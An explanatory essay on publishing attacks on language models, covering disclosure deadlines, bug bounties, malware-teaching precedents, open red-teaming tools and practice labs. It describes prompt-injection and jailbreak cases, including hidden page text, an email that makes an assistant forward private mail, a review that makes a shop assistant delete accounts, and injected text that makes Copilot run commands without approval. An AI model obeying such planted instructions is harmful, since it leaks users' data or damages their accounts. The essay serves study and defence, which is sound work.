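# Publishing attacks on language models: dual-use tools, teaching and responsible disclosure

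## What is published, and how software flaws are disclosed

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue any text it is given. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and increasingly they also read email, browse the web and operate other software on a person's behalf. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, and often add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or outputs. Academics, security firms, hobbyists and the developers' own staff keep finding inputs that get around these safeguards, and then have to decide what to make public.

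Deciding whether to publish an attack is awkward because the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers. A published prompt lets other developers check their own models and gives lecturers teaching material, but it also reaches anyone who wants to misuse it. People in software security have argued over the same choice for decades and have more or less settled on coordinated disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, allows a limited time for a fix, then publishes. Much of the dispute about language models is over how far that procedure applies to them.

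### Two kinds of attack, and who gets hurt

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator (the business that runs a product on top of the model). Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. The page's owner has added a line in white letters on a white background, so the user doesn't see it, telling any AI that reads the page to describe the soup as the best in the world. If the summary includes that praise, the injection has worked. Security researchers call this indirect injection because the instruction is in content the model reads rather than in the user's message. It works because the model takes in the user's request and the recipe as one run of text and can't reliably tell instructions from the material it is meant to work on.

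An instruction about soup is harmless. But if the instruction is in an email and the assistant has access to the inbox, it could be to forward private messages to a stranger, making the user the victim of a data leak.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. For example, an operator might tell a homework helper to give hints but never answers. A pupil then asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer to question four, and the model writes it. Here the attacker is the user, who gets the output they wanted. In serious cases, what the model helps the attacker do harms third parties.

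A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024), Anthropic, which develops Claude, offered to pay outsiders up to $15,000 for reports of new universal jailbreaks in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal if it could get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

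Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found jailbreaking in scope less often than prompt injection (27 per cent against 71 per cent). A researcher who finds a jailbreak may therefore have nowhere to report it under the usual rules, whatever they think about publishing.

"Attack tool" has two meanings in this field. Some tools attack models by generating thousands of candidate prompts, sending them to a target model, scoring the replies and building on the attempts that came closest. Others use a model to attack something else, usually ordinary software, for instance by finding a bug in a web browser and writing the code that exploits it. The debate about publishing jailbreaks and injections mostly concerns tools that attack models. Tools that use models are also relevant because they have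 sped up the discovery of ordinary software flaws so much that Google and Anthropic rewrote their disclosure rules in November 2026.

### From a description to a practice lab

"Publishing an attack" can mean several things, and people who disagree about it often have different meanings in mind. The table lists forms of release from least to most usable.

| Form of release | What the reader receives | What an attacker must still do |
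|---|---|---|
| General description | The type of attack and why it works | Devise and test working text |
| Recorded demonstration | Video or screenshots of success, often with the exact prompt blacked out | Devise the text, knowing that it can work and what success looks like |
| Payload | The exact text or code that carries out the attack | Copy it before the developer blocks it |
| Dataset of attacks | Many payloads, often sorted by type | Try them until one works |
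| Automated tool | Software that generates or runs attacks | Get access to a target and point the tool at it |
| Practice lab | A deliberately weak target, with exercises and often solutions | Nothing inside the lab; outside it, adapt the technique to a defended system |

The order runs from the releases that require the most skill to those that require the least, and does not rank how much damage they could do. A practice lab comes last because a beginner can use it to carry out a complete attack in an afternoon. But the target is not a live system, and a prompt that beats a deliberately weak model may well fail against a defended one. A tool can do more harm than a payload because it can write a new prompt once a developer has blocked the old one.

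Software security groups have long set different limits on what they publish about flaws. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body in the United States that handles reports of flaws, began publishing descriptions of unfixed flaws. Government Technology reported that it still refused to publish exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw. Project Zero, a team of Google security researchers who look for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, does release exploits. In an FAQ it has since updated, Project Zero (2019) argued that defenders use the code to check whether a patch works, to detect attacks and to decide which patches to install first. It also argued that attackers gain little, because its code normally shows only one of several steps in an attack, and turning it into a real attack takes substantial further work.

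That last argument does not apply easily to language models. The text that proves a jailbreak works is usually the same text that exploits the flaw, so an attacker has nothing more to build. Publishing a demonstration with the prompt blacked out is about the closest a jailbreaker can come to Project Zero's compromise.

Publishing software flaws is also meant to teach, as well as to put pressure on vendors. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announced that the company would automatically publish reports to its main bug bounty programme if it received them on or after 1 December 2026 and paid $10,000 or more for them. Google waits at least 30 days after the fix before publishing. The stated aim is to help "researchers and agents" learn from good reports, so Google now expects AI systems to read them too.

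### From secrecy to deadlines

Vendors have generally preferred to keep a flaw quiet until they had a fix, however long that took. Researchers who lost patience published the details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq without waiting for a fix, a practice called full disclosure. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that people who find flaws and see no qualified body publishing them often feel they have no choice but to go public and force the vendor to act.

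CERT/CC was founded in 1988 and set its disclosure deadline in 2000. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October the centre would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The rule remains in force, with almost the same wording. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It considers 45 days a hard deadline for a large organisation to meet, and doubts that a shorter one would help.

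Project Zero adopted disclosure deadlines because its members were frustrated with the alternative. For more than a decade they had let vendors choose when to disclose flaws, and by Project Zero's account many fixes took over six months and some never came. (The team calls that older arrangement "coordinated disclosure", a term most people now also use for schemes with deadlines.) Project Zero settled on 90 days and has kept adjusting the terms since, each time to reduce a different delay.

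At first Google's Project Zero published as soon as the vendor had a patch. In January 2020 it began to wait the full 90 days even when the patch came early. ZDNet's *Google Project Zero shifts to full 90-day disclosures to improve patch uptake* quoted the team's manager, Tim Willis, complaining that vendors in a hurry were "papering over the cracks" and leaving the underlying fault in place. A year later Willis (2021) introduced the "90+30" rule. If a vendor patched a flaw within 90 days, the team waited 30 days after the patch to publish the details, so that users could install the update. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. In July 2025 Willis (2025) added an early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would announce that it had done so, without the technical details. The notice was meant to alert companies that build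 other firms' components, such as chip drivers, into their own products and often pass on the fixes late.

On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) abolished the extra 30 days in *Policy and Disclosure*. She argued that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch so fast that it is reasonable, if imperfect, to assume they need no time, and that on this assumption secrecy after the patch protects nobody. Her team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. It now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not they have been fixed. The period drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

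Vendors had objected that an immediate cut to the deadline would expose unfixed flaws while they were still rebuilding their processes, and would push Project Zero's bugs ahead of worse ones from other people. They also argued that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich replied with the staged timetable, which addresses the first and third objections better than the second.

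Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days after Project Zero's announcement, covers flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. It cut the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the change applies to reports made from 1 January 2027, and Anthropic will withhold full technical details until 30 days after a patch becomes available.

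OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the timing of disclosure open-ended by default, because OpenAI expected models to find more bugs, and harder ones, and maintainers to need longer to deal with them. Anthropic expected much the same of its own models but drew the opposite conclusion about timing.

| Who reports the flaw | When the flaw becomes public | Does severity change the date? |
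|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report, with exceptions | It can |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | No |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 or 45 | Yes |
| OpenAI (2025 policy) | No set date | No set date to change |

Anthropic allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, as does the Google policy that Project Zero follows in such cases.

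Some disclosure practices are now mandatory. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that United States civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy and that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run a coordinated disclosure process. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how vendors should receive reports and issue advisories.

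### One flaw, step by step

The following example leaves out the problems that can arise during disclosure, which CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* covers in a section on troubleshooting. Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed image crashes a photo viewer in a way that would let the image's creator run their own code on the machine.

The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the vendor's security address, not on the public bug tracker. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is a fair guide to what the report contains: a summary of the impact, the affected versions, steps that reproduce the flaw or a small program that demonstrates it, and, where feasible, a ready-made environment to run it in. At OpenAI, a security engineer reviews each report before it is sent. If the vendor never answers, the researcher can turn to CERT/CC. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview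 of the Coordination Process*, the centre checks the report, may decline it because the flaw is minor or staff are short, and otherwise tries to contact the vendor itself. The 45-day period before disclosure starts with the centre's first attempt at contact, so a vendor cannot delay disclosure by not replying.

Next the vendor confirms the flaw by reproducing the crash on its own machines. Sometimes it instead replies that the report is invalid or that it will not issue a fix. Project Zero then publishes immediately, with its own assessment. It argues that there is no reason to keep a bug secret if the vendor does not consider it a security problem. The team also says that vendors have examined its reports more carefully since it began doing this.

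The vendor then grades the flaw, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives it a score from 0 to 10 based on a fixed set of questions. These include whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network or only from the machine itself, whether the victim has to do something first, and whether a successful attack would expose data, alter it or stop the system working. The photo flaw's score is lower because the victim must open the picture, but the attacker's ability to run code raises it. A flaw of this type is typically rated "high" (7.0 to 8.9), and scores of 9.0 or more are "critical". Vendors use the scores to decide what to fix first. Silvanovich accepts that use but refuses to base the publication date on severity, because severity doesn't affect whether attackers will find the flaw.

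Engineers write the fix, and a careful researcher tests it. Project Zero has seen first patches that were incomplete and some that introduced a new flaw. Releasing a patch also partly reveals the original flaw, because attackers compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

The flaw also needs an identifier that everyone shares. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, has run since 1999, gives each flaw a number. Organisations authorised by MITRE, often the vendors themselves, assign the numbers. CERT/CC assigns one when no vendor involved can or will, or when several are involved and it is unclear which of them should. A hospital's IT department, for example, can use the number to check whether a flaw it has just read about is one it has already fixed.

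The vendor then issues an advisory telling its customers which versions have the flaw and what to install. If CERT/CC handled the case, it publishes its own note, which credits the finder and includes the vendor's statement even if the vendor disputes its assessment. The CVE record goes to the National Vulnerability Database, which adds its own entry, according to CERT/CC's chart of the process.

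The technical details come out last, and how long users have to update before then depends heavily on the disclosure rule. Suppose the patch for the photo viewer ships on day 47. Under Project Zero's old 90+30 rule, the details would have followed on day 77. Under the present rule they appear on day 90, which gives users 43 days to update. The 60-day rule will leave them 13 days. The 30-day rule is meant to make vendors work faster, but if this vendor still took 47 days, the details would come out on day 30, 17 days before the patch.

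### Why set a deadline at all

The case for disclosure deadlines is economic. The vendor has to spend engineers' time on a patch now, while the losses from the attack it prevents would mostly fall on others. A vendor that bears only part of its users' losses will fix flaws later than its users would want, and secrecy makes it even easier to wait because nobody outside knows about the flaw. A deadline shifts some of the losses back to the vendor through angry customers and bad press. Publishing immediately would be no better, because users would face a publicly known flaw with no patch to install. The best deadline is somewhere in between, depending on how long a fix takes when the vendor really tries, how fast users update, and how likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own before it is published.

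If *r* is the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw on any one day, the chance that the flaw is still private after *T* days is (1 − *r*)^*T*. With *r* at 0.1 per cent, a flaw has about a 91 per cent chance of staying private for 90 days. With *r* at 1 per cent, that chance falls to about 40 per cent, compared with about 74 per cent over 30 days. These values of *r* are invented, and Project Zero admits that it cannot know for sure when an attacker found a flaw first, only that this happens regularly enough to matter. But the calculation shows why people who believe that *r* has jumped want shorter embargoes (agreed periods of secrecy).

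Whether deadlines speed up patching is harder to show. The longest run of figures available is Project Zero's own. By 29 July 2025 it had set a 90-day deadline on 2,131 flaws, and only 95 had become public without a patch, a success rate of 95.5 per cent. One vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years of reports on the same product, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

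The headline rate makes vendors look somewhat faster than they were, because it includes fixes made during a grace period. From February 2015, Project Zero allowed an extra 14 days to vendors who had nearly finished a fix. Of the 1,927 flaws it counted from then on, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5 per cent) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The policy of November 2026 abolishes the grace period. Without it, at the same pace of patching, the team would have published 298 of those flaws before a fix was out, instead of 60.

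These figures include no comparison with similar flaws reported to the same vendors without a deadline, so they cannot separate the effect of the deadline from a general speedup across the industry. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports at the expense of reports without deadlines, so part of the measured speed may come from slower fixes for flaws that other people reported. Deadlines probably had some effect on vendors who used to take six months, but this evidence does not show how large it was.

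A deadline gives maintainers a reason to fix a flaw but no extra people to do the work. Anthropic (2026) reported on its disclosure dashboard that by 2 November it had sent 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, and that to its knowledge 629 of those flaws had patches. That is about one in eight, though some of the reports may have been recent. Volunteers maintain many such projects, with no sales to protect and no engineers to reassign, so the economic argument applies less to them than to a large company. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that under Project Zero's new rule maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic's response, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, is to send a patch or a workaround with each report where it can, and it has also given maintainers 30 extra days on serious flaws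 already past the old deadline.

### What the procedure takes for granted

All this machinery rests on conditions so ordinary in software that the rules seldom spell them out.

Someone has to be responsible for fixing the flaw. That is easy to settle for the photo viewer, but harder when one company's faulty component is used in fifty other companies' products. Project Zero and CERT/CC handle such cases differently. Project Zero by default tells only the party that must write the fix, because it has found that sharing more widely under embargo leads to leaks and slower patches. CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models would raise the same problem, and some of those companies might have no channel for receiving a report. Piao and colleagues found none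 at 96 of the 264 AI vendors they studied.

A software fault has to be reproducible, and a program either crashes on a given picture or it does not. Cattell and colleagues point out that machine-learning models have no such clear line between exploited and unexploited states, and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. One spam message that slips through a filter is hardly worth a report, but a simple recipe for getting any message through is. The company hosting a model can also change it without telling anyone, after which nobody outside can check whether the original report was right. The CVE catalogue has covered such flaws unevenly. By Cattell and colleagues' count, MITRE had recognised two flaws in machine-learning systems by 2024, one of which let an outsider run code by an attack through a language model. A way of fooling the malware detector of the security firm Cylance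 got a note from CERT/CC but no CVE number. Cattell and colleagues propose a separate procedure for models.

A fix has to last. In software, an engineer can usually find and replace the faulty lines, but Willis complained in 2020 about patches that left the underlying fault in place. For a model, the remedy may be retraining, a change of architecture or a narrower statement of what the product is for, and these may not close a jailbreak or an injection permanently.

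Users have to be able to install the fix. As Willis put it in 2025, a flaw is over for the user only when the update is on their device. The months lost between a fix and its installation have driven half of Project Zero's rule changes. Hosted models have an advantage here because when the developer changes the model on its own servers, every user gets the change at once. If people download a model and run it themselves, the developer cannot recall the copies.

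An embargo also requires that other people be slow to find the same flaw; otherwise it only keeps defenders from learning about it. Anthropic, quoted by ITPro, said the old policies were based on the assumptions that fixes moved at human speed and that rediscovery was unlikely, and that "neither assumption holds today". Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This is a loose measure of the danger because it counts reports from bounty hunters and leaves out criminals. Google also does not give the growth in reports overall, so the share of flaws that two people find independently may have risen much less than fifteenfold. Finding a jailbreak takes even less equipment than finding a software bug, often just an account and some patience, so it is risky to assume that the first person to report a prompt was the first to find it.

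## The case for publishing working attacks and tools

Michael Bargury, a security researcher, accepts coordinated disclosure for flaws that vendors can fix. He objects to using it for prompt injection. In April 2025, in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argued that researchers should share injections openly, as they share malware, and keep disclosure programmes for mistakes in how an agent is built. (An agent is a model that can act for its user, for instance by browsing the web or sending email.)

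### Treating injections like malware

Bargury starts from the claim that nobody can fix prompt injection. A vendor can block the prompt in a researcher's report, but Bargury thinks this protects few users because someone will find another working prompt, often on the same day.

If that is right, calling an injection "fixed" misleads defenders. A security team may stop worrying even though an attacker can still reword the prompt, take over the agent and do anything the agent can do for its user.

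Bargury also regards the exposure as a trade-off that vendors choose. An agent that can operate a whole computer is more useful than one that can only read a page, but more dangerous when someone hijacks it. He puts OpenAI's Operator and Claude's Computer Use at the powerful end, where people use them at their own peril. A company choosing an agent needs to know how much risk it is taking on, and he doubts that it can judge this without vivid examples of what can go wrong. He also doesn't expect vendors to hold back risky features unless the public can see the risks.

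Vendors can also take a risk without realising it, and he thinks disclosure programmes are useful in those cases. He wants the reports to focus on the agent's architecture. Suppose an email assistant can send messages to any address without asking its user. The vendor can fix that by adding an approval step. The wording of the email that made the assistant forward a private message matters much less, because many other wordings would have worked.

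A researcher often finds the design fault and the prompt together, and publishing the email's text also reveals that the assistant sends mail without approval. The sensible way to follow Bargury's rule is to report the missing approval step, give the vendor time to add it, and then publish the prompt, much as in ordinary coordinated disclosure.

His argument also applies only to prompt injections. A company that buys an agent can use a published injection to decide whether to trust the agent with its inbox. But when a jailbreak helps someone build a weapon, the victims never chose the model, so informing customers doesn't protect them.

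### What the hash of a prompt would be

Bargury bases his proposal on a comparison with malware. An operating system that runs any program will run harmful ones too, so nobody treats each new virus as a flaw in Windows and reports it privately to Microsoft. Researchers publicly share the virus, "or rather its hash" in his words, as soon as they can.

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always produces the same string, so a company can search its machines for a known virus without holding a copy. Nobody can rebuild the virus from the hash. Publishing a hash therefore helps defenders and gives attackers almost nothing except the knowledge that their virus has been detected.

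The hash of a prompt would be just as safe to publish but nearly useless, because changing one comma produces a different hash and leaves the instruction to the model unchanged. Malware authors also alter their files to escape detection, but rewording a sentence takes no programming.

One substitute is to share the prompt itself, as the platform PromptIntel does with the hostile prompts it collects. Filigran's *PromptIntel* describes a connector that copies the raw text of each prompt into a company's threat-tracking software. Defenders can then read the full prompt, but so could an attacker with access.

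Another option is to share a detection rule. dogesec, which builds software for exchanging threat data, prefers this because matching the exact text of a prompt is too brittle. Its rules are for NOVA, an open-source program in beta that can look for keywords, text similar in meaning to a given example, or anything a language model judges to fit a description. Thomas Roccia, who created PromptIntel and NOVA, took the rule format from YARA, a language malware analysts use to describe families of files.

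A NOVA rule is probably the nearest thing to a hash for prompts, and an analyst can write one without having the prompt. In one report, Anthropic described attackers' methods but withheld their exact prompts. An article in the AI Incident Database inferred what those prompts might have been and proposed writing NOVA rules from the inferences. But without the original prompts, outsiders can't check whether such rules would have caught them.

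Rules also reveal more to attackers than hashes do. A list of keywords shows an attacker which words to avoid, and a good description of the attack may be enough for a skilled person to write a new version. Only some defenders can use rules. People run antivirus software on their own computers, but someone using a hosted chatbot usually has nowhere to install a filter and depends on the operator.

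The comparison is also weak because much of the malware that analysts share is already in circulation, whereas a researcher who publishes a new injection may be giving attackers something they didn't have. That is more like writing a new virus, which the antivirus industry has fiercely opposed even in a locked classroom. Malware practice is therefore a better argument for publishing detection rules, and perhaps prompts that criminals already use, than for publishing new attack prompts. Bargury's wish to show buyers what can go wrong is a good reason to publish demonstrations, but buyers might learn most of what they need from a video with the prompt blacked out.

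### Learning an attack by carrying it out

Teachers can also use working attacks to give students practical experience. George Ledin, who taught a course on viruses and worms at Sonoma State University in California, thought that computer science students should write malware as well as study it. *Teaching Viruses and Worms* (Schneier, 2007) quotes him as saying that "Reading a book is not enough" and comparing the practice to field training for police and clinical experience for surgeons.

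People who favour practical teaching argue that beginners learn the limits of language model defences by breaking them. A beginner who wants a chatbot to keep a secret will tell it never to reveal the secret, which looks sufficient until someone tries to extract it. After extracting it themselves in a minute or two, the beginner adds a filter for the secret word, gets round that too, and gradually stops trusting any single defence. A lecturer could explain this in a sentence, but people who favour practical teaching doubt that the explanation would change how the student builds the next product.

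Gandalf, a free online game from the security company Lakera, takes players through much the same sequence. Players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The chatbot has no defences on the first level and an instruction to keep the password secret on the next. Later levels add filters on its replies, a second model that checks whether a reply leaks anything, and screening of the player's messages. The game itself exposes little, because the passwords protect nothing and players have to find their own wording unless they look up a solution. But Lakera sees every attempt and has released a large collection of them for research.

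HackAPrompt, an online contest held in 2023, awarded prizes for making models print a set phrase instead of doing the task in their instructions, across ten levels of difficulty. The phrase was harmless, but the targets included OpenAI models then in commercial use, and the organisers later published more than 600,000 of the prompts. Anyone can search the dataset for techniques that worked on real products, and it also includes many more attempts that failed.

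PortSwigger, a company that makes software for testing websites, runs free practice labs. In one, a fictional online shop has a chat assistant that can look up products and manage accounts. The student posts a product review with a hidden instruction. When a simulated customer asks the assistant about that product, the assistant deletes the customer's account. PortSwigger publishes the full solution. The solution is specific to this shop, but the method might work on any assistant that reads customer reviews and can change accounts.

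### The Calgary virus course

In May 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course called "Computer Viruses and Malware", which John Aycock would teach that autumn. Universities in the United States and Europe already taught the subject, but ITBusiness.ca reported that Calgary's students would create malware in a controlled laboratory for their assignments. According to Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003), Aycock's reason was that computer professionals need to be able to write a virus to stop one.

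The antivirus industry was appalled, and more than 160 people in it signed a public letter against the course. Two associations of antivirus professionals said in a joint statement, quoted in eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy*, that the internet already held enough viruses for students to dissect, and that a student could learn how infection works from a safe program without the part that reproduces. Graham Cluley of the antivirus firm Sophos told Times Higher Education that there were already 80,000 viruses, and that none of his staff who stopped malicious code had ever needed to write any.

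The course had some defenders. Doug Dagworthy, a manager at a computing firm in Buffalo, New York, told eWeek that real virus writers already had all the tools they needed and that he liked "arming the good guys". Scott Cruzen, a reader who wrote to Virus Bulletin, conceded that nobody has to write viruses to learn how to protect against them, but thought writing them was probably the easiest way to learn. He also suspected that antivirus companies had little interest in lasting solutions because they made their money from update subscriptions.

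Calgary took elaborate precautions, which Aycock and Barker (2004) described in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*. About a tenth of the course covered law and another tenth covered ethics, all before any student entered the laboratory. Students signed a contract drawn up by the university's lawyers. They worked in pairs on machines that stayed locked unless both partners had logged in, so misuse would need both to agree. The laboratory was a brick-walled room with one alarmed door, two cameras and no connection to the outside network. Students could not bring in disks or phones, and they put discarded printouts through a slot into a locked cabinet for shredding. The computers ran the viruses inside a simulated machine that used a different operating system from its host. When the course ended, technicians wiped the drives and the printer's memory. Aycock and Barker admitted that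 their plan for an escape covered little beyond a forensic investigation.

No malware seems to have escaped from the university courses that taught about it. Ford and Allen (2008) looked back after five years in *Malware teaching considered harmful?* and found no immediate damage from Aycock's classes or his students. The industry was friendlier when Calgary added a course on writing spam and spyware in 2005, and EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* quoted the head of a filtering company who would rather hire engineers with such training. Ledin's course in spring 2007 also released no new malware, according to Schneier, but it hardly tested the danger because nobody in it wrote a virus for a class project.

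Ford and Allen, who taught malware at the Florida Institute of Technology, thought their colleagues had chosen the wrong method, because the risks of writing viruses in class outweighed the benefits. Their own students signed a statement forbidding them to write malware and learned from harmless programs instead, such as a simple hook into the operating system that showed how a virus could hide. Ford and Allen conceded that the thrill of restricted knowledge probably helps students learn, but they knew of no study that had measured this effect for malware. They also thought the industry's loud complaints mainly gave virus-writing courses publicity.

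Gandalf is closer to the Florida course than to Calgary's, since its target is harmless. But a harmless target is less effective at containing prompts than at containing viruses. Aycock could keep virus files behind a locked door, whereas a student who has learned to extract a password from the game with prompts can try the same approach on a commercial chatbot. Calgary's clean record is good evidence that a careful university can contain viruses, but little evidence of what students do with techniques they remember.

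### Open tools and the example of Metasploit

People learn one attack at a time from games and labs. Two free tools run attacks in bulk, and companies use them to test their own models before release.

Nvidia maintains garak, a scanner that tests a model by sending it prompts from a library of known attacks. Each part of the library covers one type of weakness, such as leaking training data or obeying instructions hidden in encoded text. Garak checks the replies for signs of success and reports how often each type of attack worked. Attackers can download the library too, but many of its attacks come from earlier publications, so garak mainly makes them more convenient to use.

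PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024, is more of a toolkit for producing new prompts. The tester chooses a target and an objective. PyRIT can automatically rewrite prompts, for instance by translating them, and score the replies. It can also have a second model converse with the target, writing each message based on the target's last reply.

Supporters of releasing such tools argue that a small company has no team of specialists to attack its chatbot, but with a free scanner, one engineer can run the same tests that a large developer runs and repeat them whenever the model changes. They often point to Metasploit, a free program for breaking into computers, which has become a standard tool for security professionals.

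HD Moore announced Metasploit on 6 October 2003 in *MetaSploit Exploit Framework v1.0*. He worked for a security firm that did penetration testing, which means clients paid it to break into their own networks. Moore (2010) recalled in *Metasploit and Money* that most exploit code on the internet was useless for penetration testing. The people who wrote it left out information a tester needed to adapt it to another machine, and included settings that worked only on their own machines. Metasploit put reliable versions of exploits into a common format, so that the user could choose an exploit and separately choose what to run on the target once it worked. The first version had 11 exploits. By October 2006 there were more than 150, and Moore estimated that 90,000 people had downloaded the latest release that year.

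People initially told Moore that Metasploit was a terrible idea or so badly made that he should drop it. By the second version, in April 2004, they were calling it a tool for "script kiddies", attackers who run other people's programs without understanding them. *Open-Source Exploit Tool* (Hachman, 2004) describes a security conference that July where Moore and a colleague took over Windows and Mac machines on stage, and where one researcher in the audience had the same worry. Moore said in Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019) that people did not at first consider Metasploit safe to use, or in many cases legal. In runZero's *Microsoft tried to get me fired weekly*, he said that Microsoft phoned his employer every week to try to get him fired. This is Moore's own account, on the site of a company he founded.

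In CRN's *Is The Metasploit Hacking Tool Too Good?*, Moore answered that testers couldn't do their jobs without exploit code. He said it also helped people detect attacks and check patches, two reasons Project Zero later gave for releasing it. Companies already sold similar tools to anyone who could afford them. The Metasploit project also said, in eWeek's *Open-Source Tool Roots Out More Exploits*, that it based most of its modules on public code, and that in a few cases where it published first, criminal groups turned out to have had an exploit for some time. Moore later argued on The Decibel Podcast that if researchers kept exploits to themselves, software vendors would have all the power and their customers none.

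Some of what he released is harder to defend on those grounds. In 2006 the project was preparing a module that disguised attacks on web browsers so that antivirus software would miss them. A tester might use it to check a client's defences, but it doesn't show whether a patch works. Earlier that year Moore had written an exploit for an unpatched Windows flaw. CRN credited him with pushing Microsoft to release its fix five days early, but said he had left users more exposed than if he had worked with the company quietly.

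The security profession eventually accepted Metasploit. Rapid7, a security company, bought it in October 2009 and kept it free. The purchase shows that defenders found the program useful enough to pay for its development, but not whether they gained more from it than criminals did.

Daniel Miessler, who tests AI systems for a living, wrote *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (2025) in reply to Disesdi Susanna Cox, who wanted testers to stop publishing their prompts. (OPSEC, or operational security, is the practice of keeping one's methods from an opponent.) He read her as treating injections like zero-day exploits, which target flaws that have no patch yet and which most security people agree not to release at once. He thought injections were more like Metasploit's modules. He argued that defenders need to see how attacks work, and that a defence that stops between 50 and 90 per cent of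 them is still well worth having.

He also argued that attackers lose little when testers keep quiet, because anyone who wants to attack on a large scale already knows how to write a program that combines and varies prompts. For a similar reason, the software maintainer Jeremy Stanley wrote in oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that he was tempted to give up embargoes for any flaw found with a language model.

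Miessler's comparison is weakest on patching. When administrators complained that Metasploit could break into their systems, Moore answered, "Well, you should patch your systems." If Bargury is right that no patch exists for injections, someone who publishes one can't give that answer. Miessler replies that partial defences can stand in for a patch. His case then depends on how well those defences work, and he gives no source for his figure of 50 to 90 per cent. His evidence that openness helps defenders more than attackers is also weak. It comes from research by his own AI system, which used more than 64 AI agents to argue the two sides, and he describes the results as mixed.

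Miessler doesn't favour publishing everything, either. He and the testers he knows may describe a technique or a new type of attack, but they keep back the exact prompts that worked against their clients.

### The Month of AI Bugs

In July 2006 Moore published a browser flaw every day, calling the series the "month of browser bugs". Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, used the same format for AI agents in August 2025. His 29 posts were mostly about assistants that write and run code, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Cursor and Devin. In many of the posts, an indirect injection could make the assistant leak its user's private data or run an attacker's commands on the user's machine.

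Moore's project had let each member decide when to release an exploit, but Rehberger told vendors before publishing. He wrote in Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) that he had reported the vulnerabilities in every coding agent he reviewed. Many vendors fixed the flaws quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped answering.

Rehberger published the flaws whether or not vendors had fixed them. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, went through the first fifteen posts and found "an alarming number of cases" in which the vendor had done nothing in the 90 or 120 days it was given. The fix rate is hard to work out because most titles listed in Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* give no status. The list marks two posts on the coding agent Amp as fixed, and at least three flaws, in Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, received CVE numbers.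 Rehberger's later conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), describes responses ranging from rapid fixes to none.

He said he published unfixed flaws so that users could protect themselves and make informed decisions about risk. He also hoped that developers and testers would learn to spot common mistakes, and that users would start asking vendors whether a product can be secure at all. The project's site, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), adds that exposing unresponsive vendors should encourage them to act. The 2026 paper argues that vendors increasingly treat insecure designs as normal and leave users to deal with the risk.

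The pattern of fixes partly supports Bargury's distinction between prompts and architecture. Injected text could make Copilot change its own settings so that it ran commands without asking the user. That is a specific design fault, the kind he thinks researchers should report to the vendor. Devin, however, had no protection against injections that ran commands, and running commands is much of what a coding agent is for. Willison thought that fixing most of the unfixed flaws would have made the tools much less useful. A customer who knows this can keep the agent away from passwords and private files, which is the informed choice Bargury has in mind. But several posts also included the injected text itself, which is more useful to attackers than to customers.

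Private reporting can leave users unaware of a flaw even when it works well for the researcher. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that the three companies had paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents but had not publicised the flaws. When a vendor has no plan to fix or announce a flaw, its customers may learn about it only if the finder publishes it.

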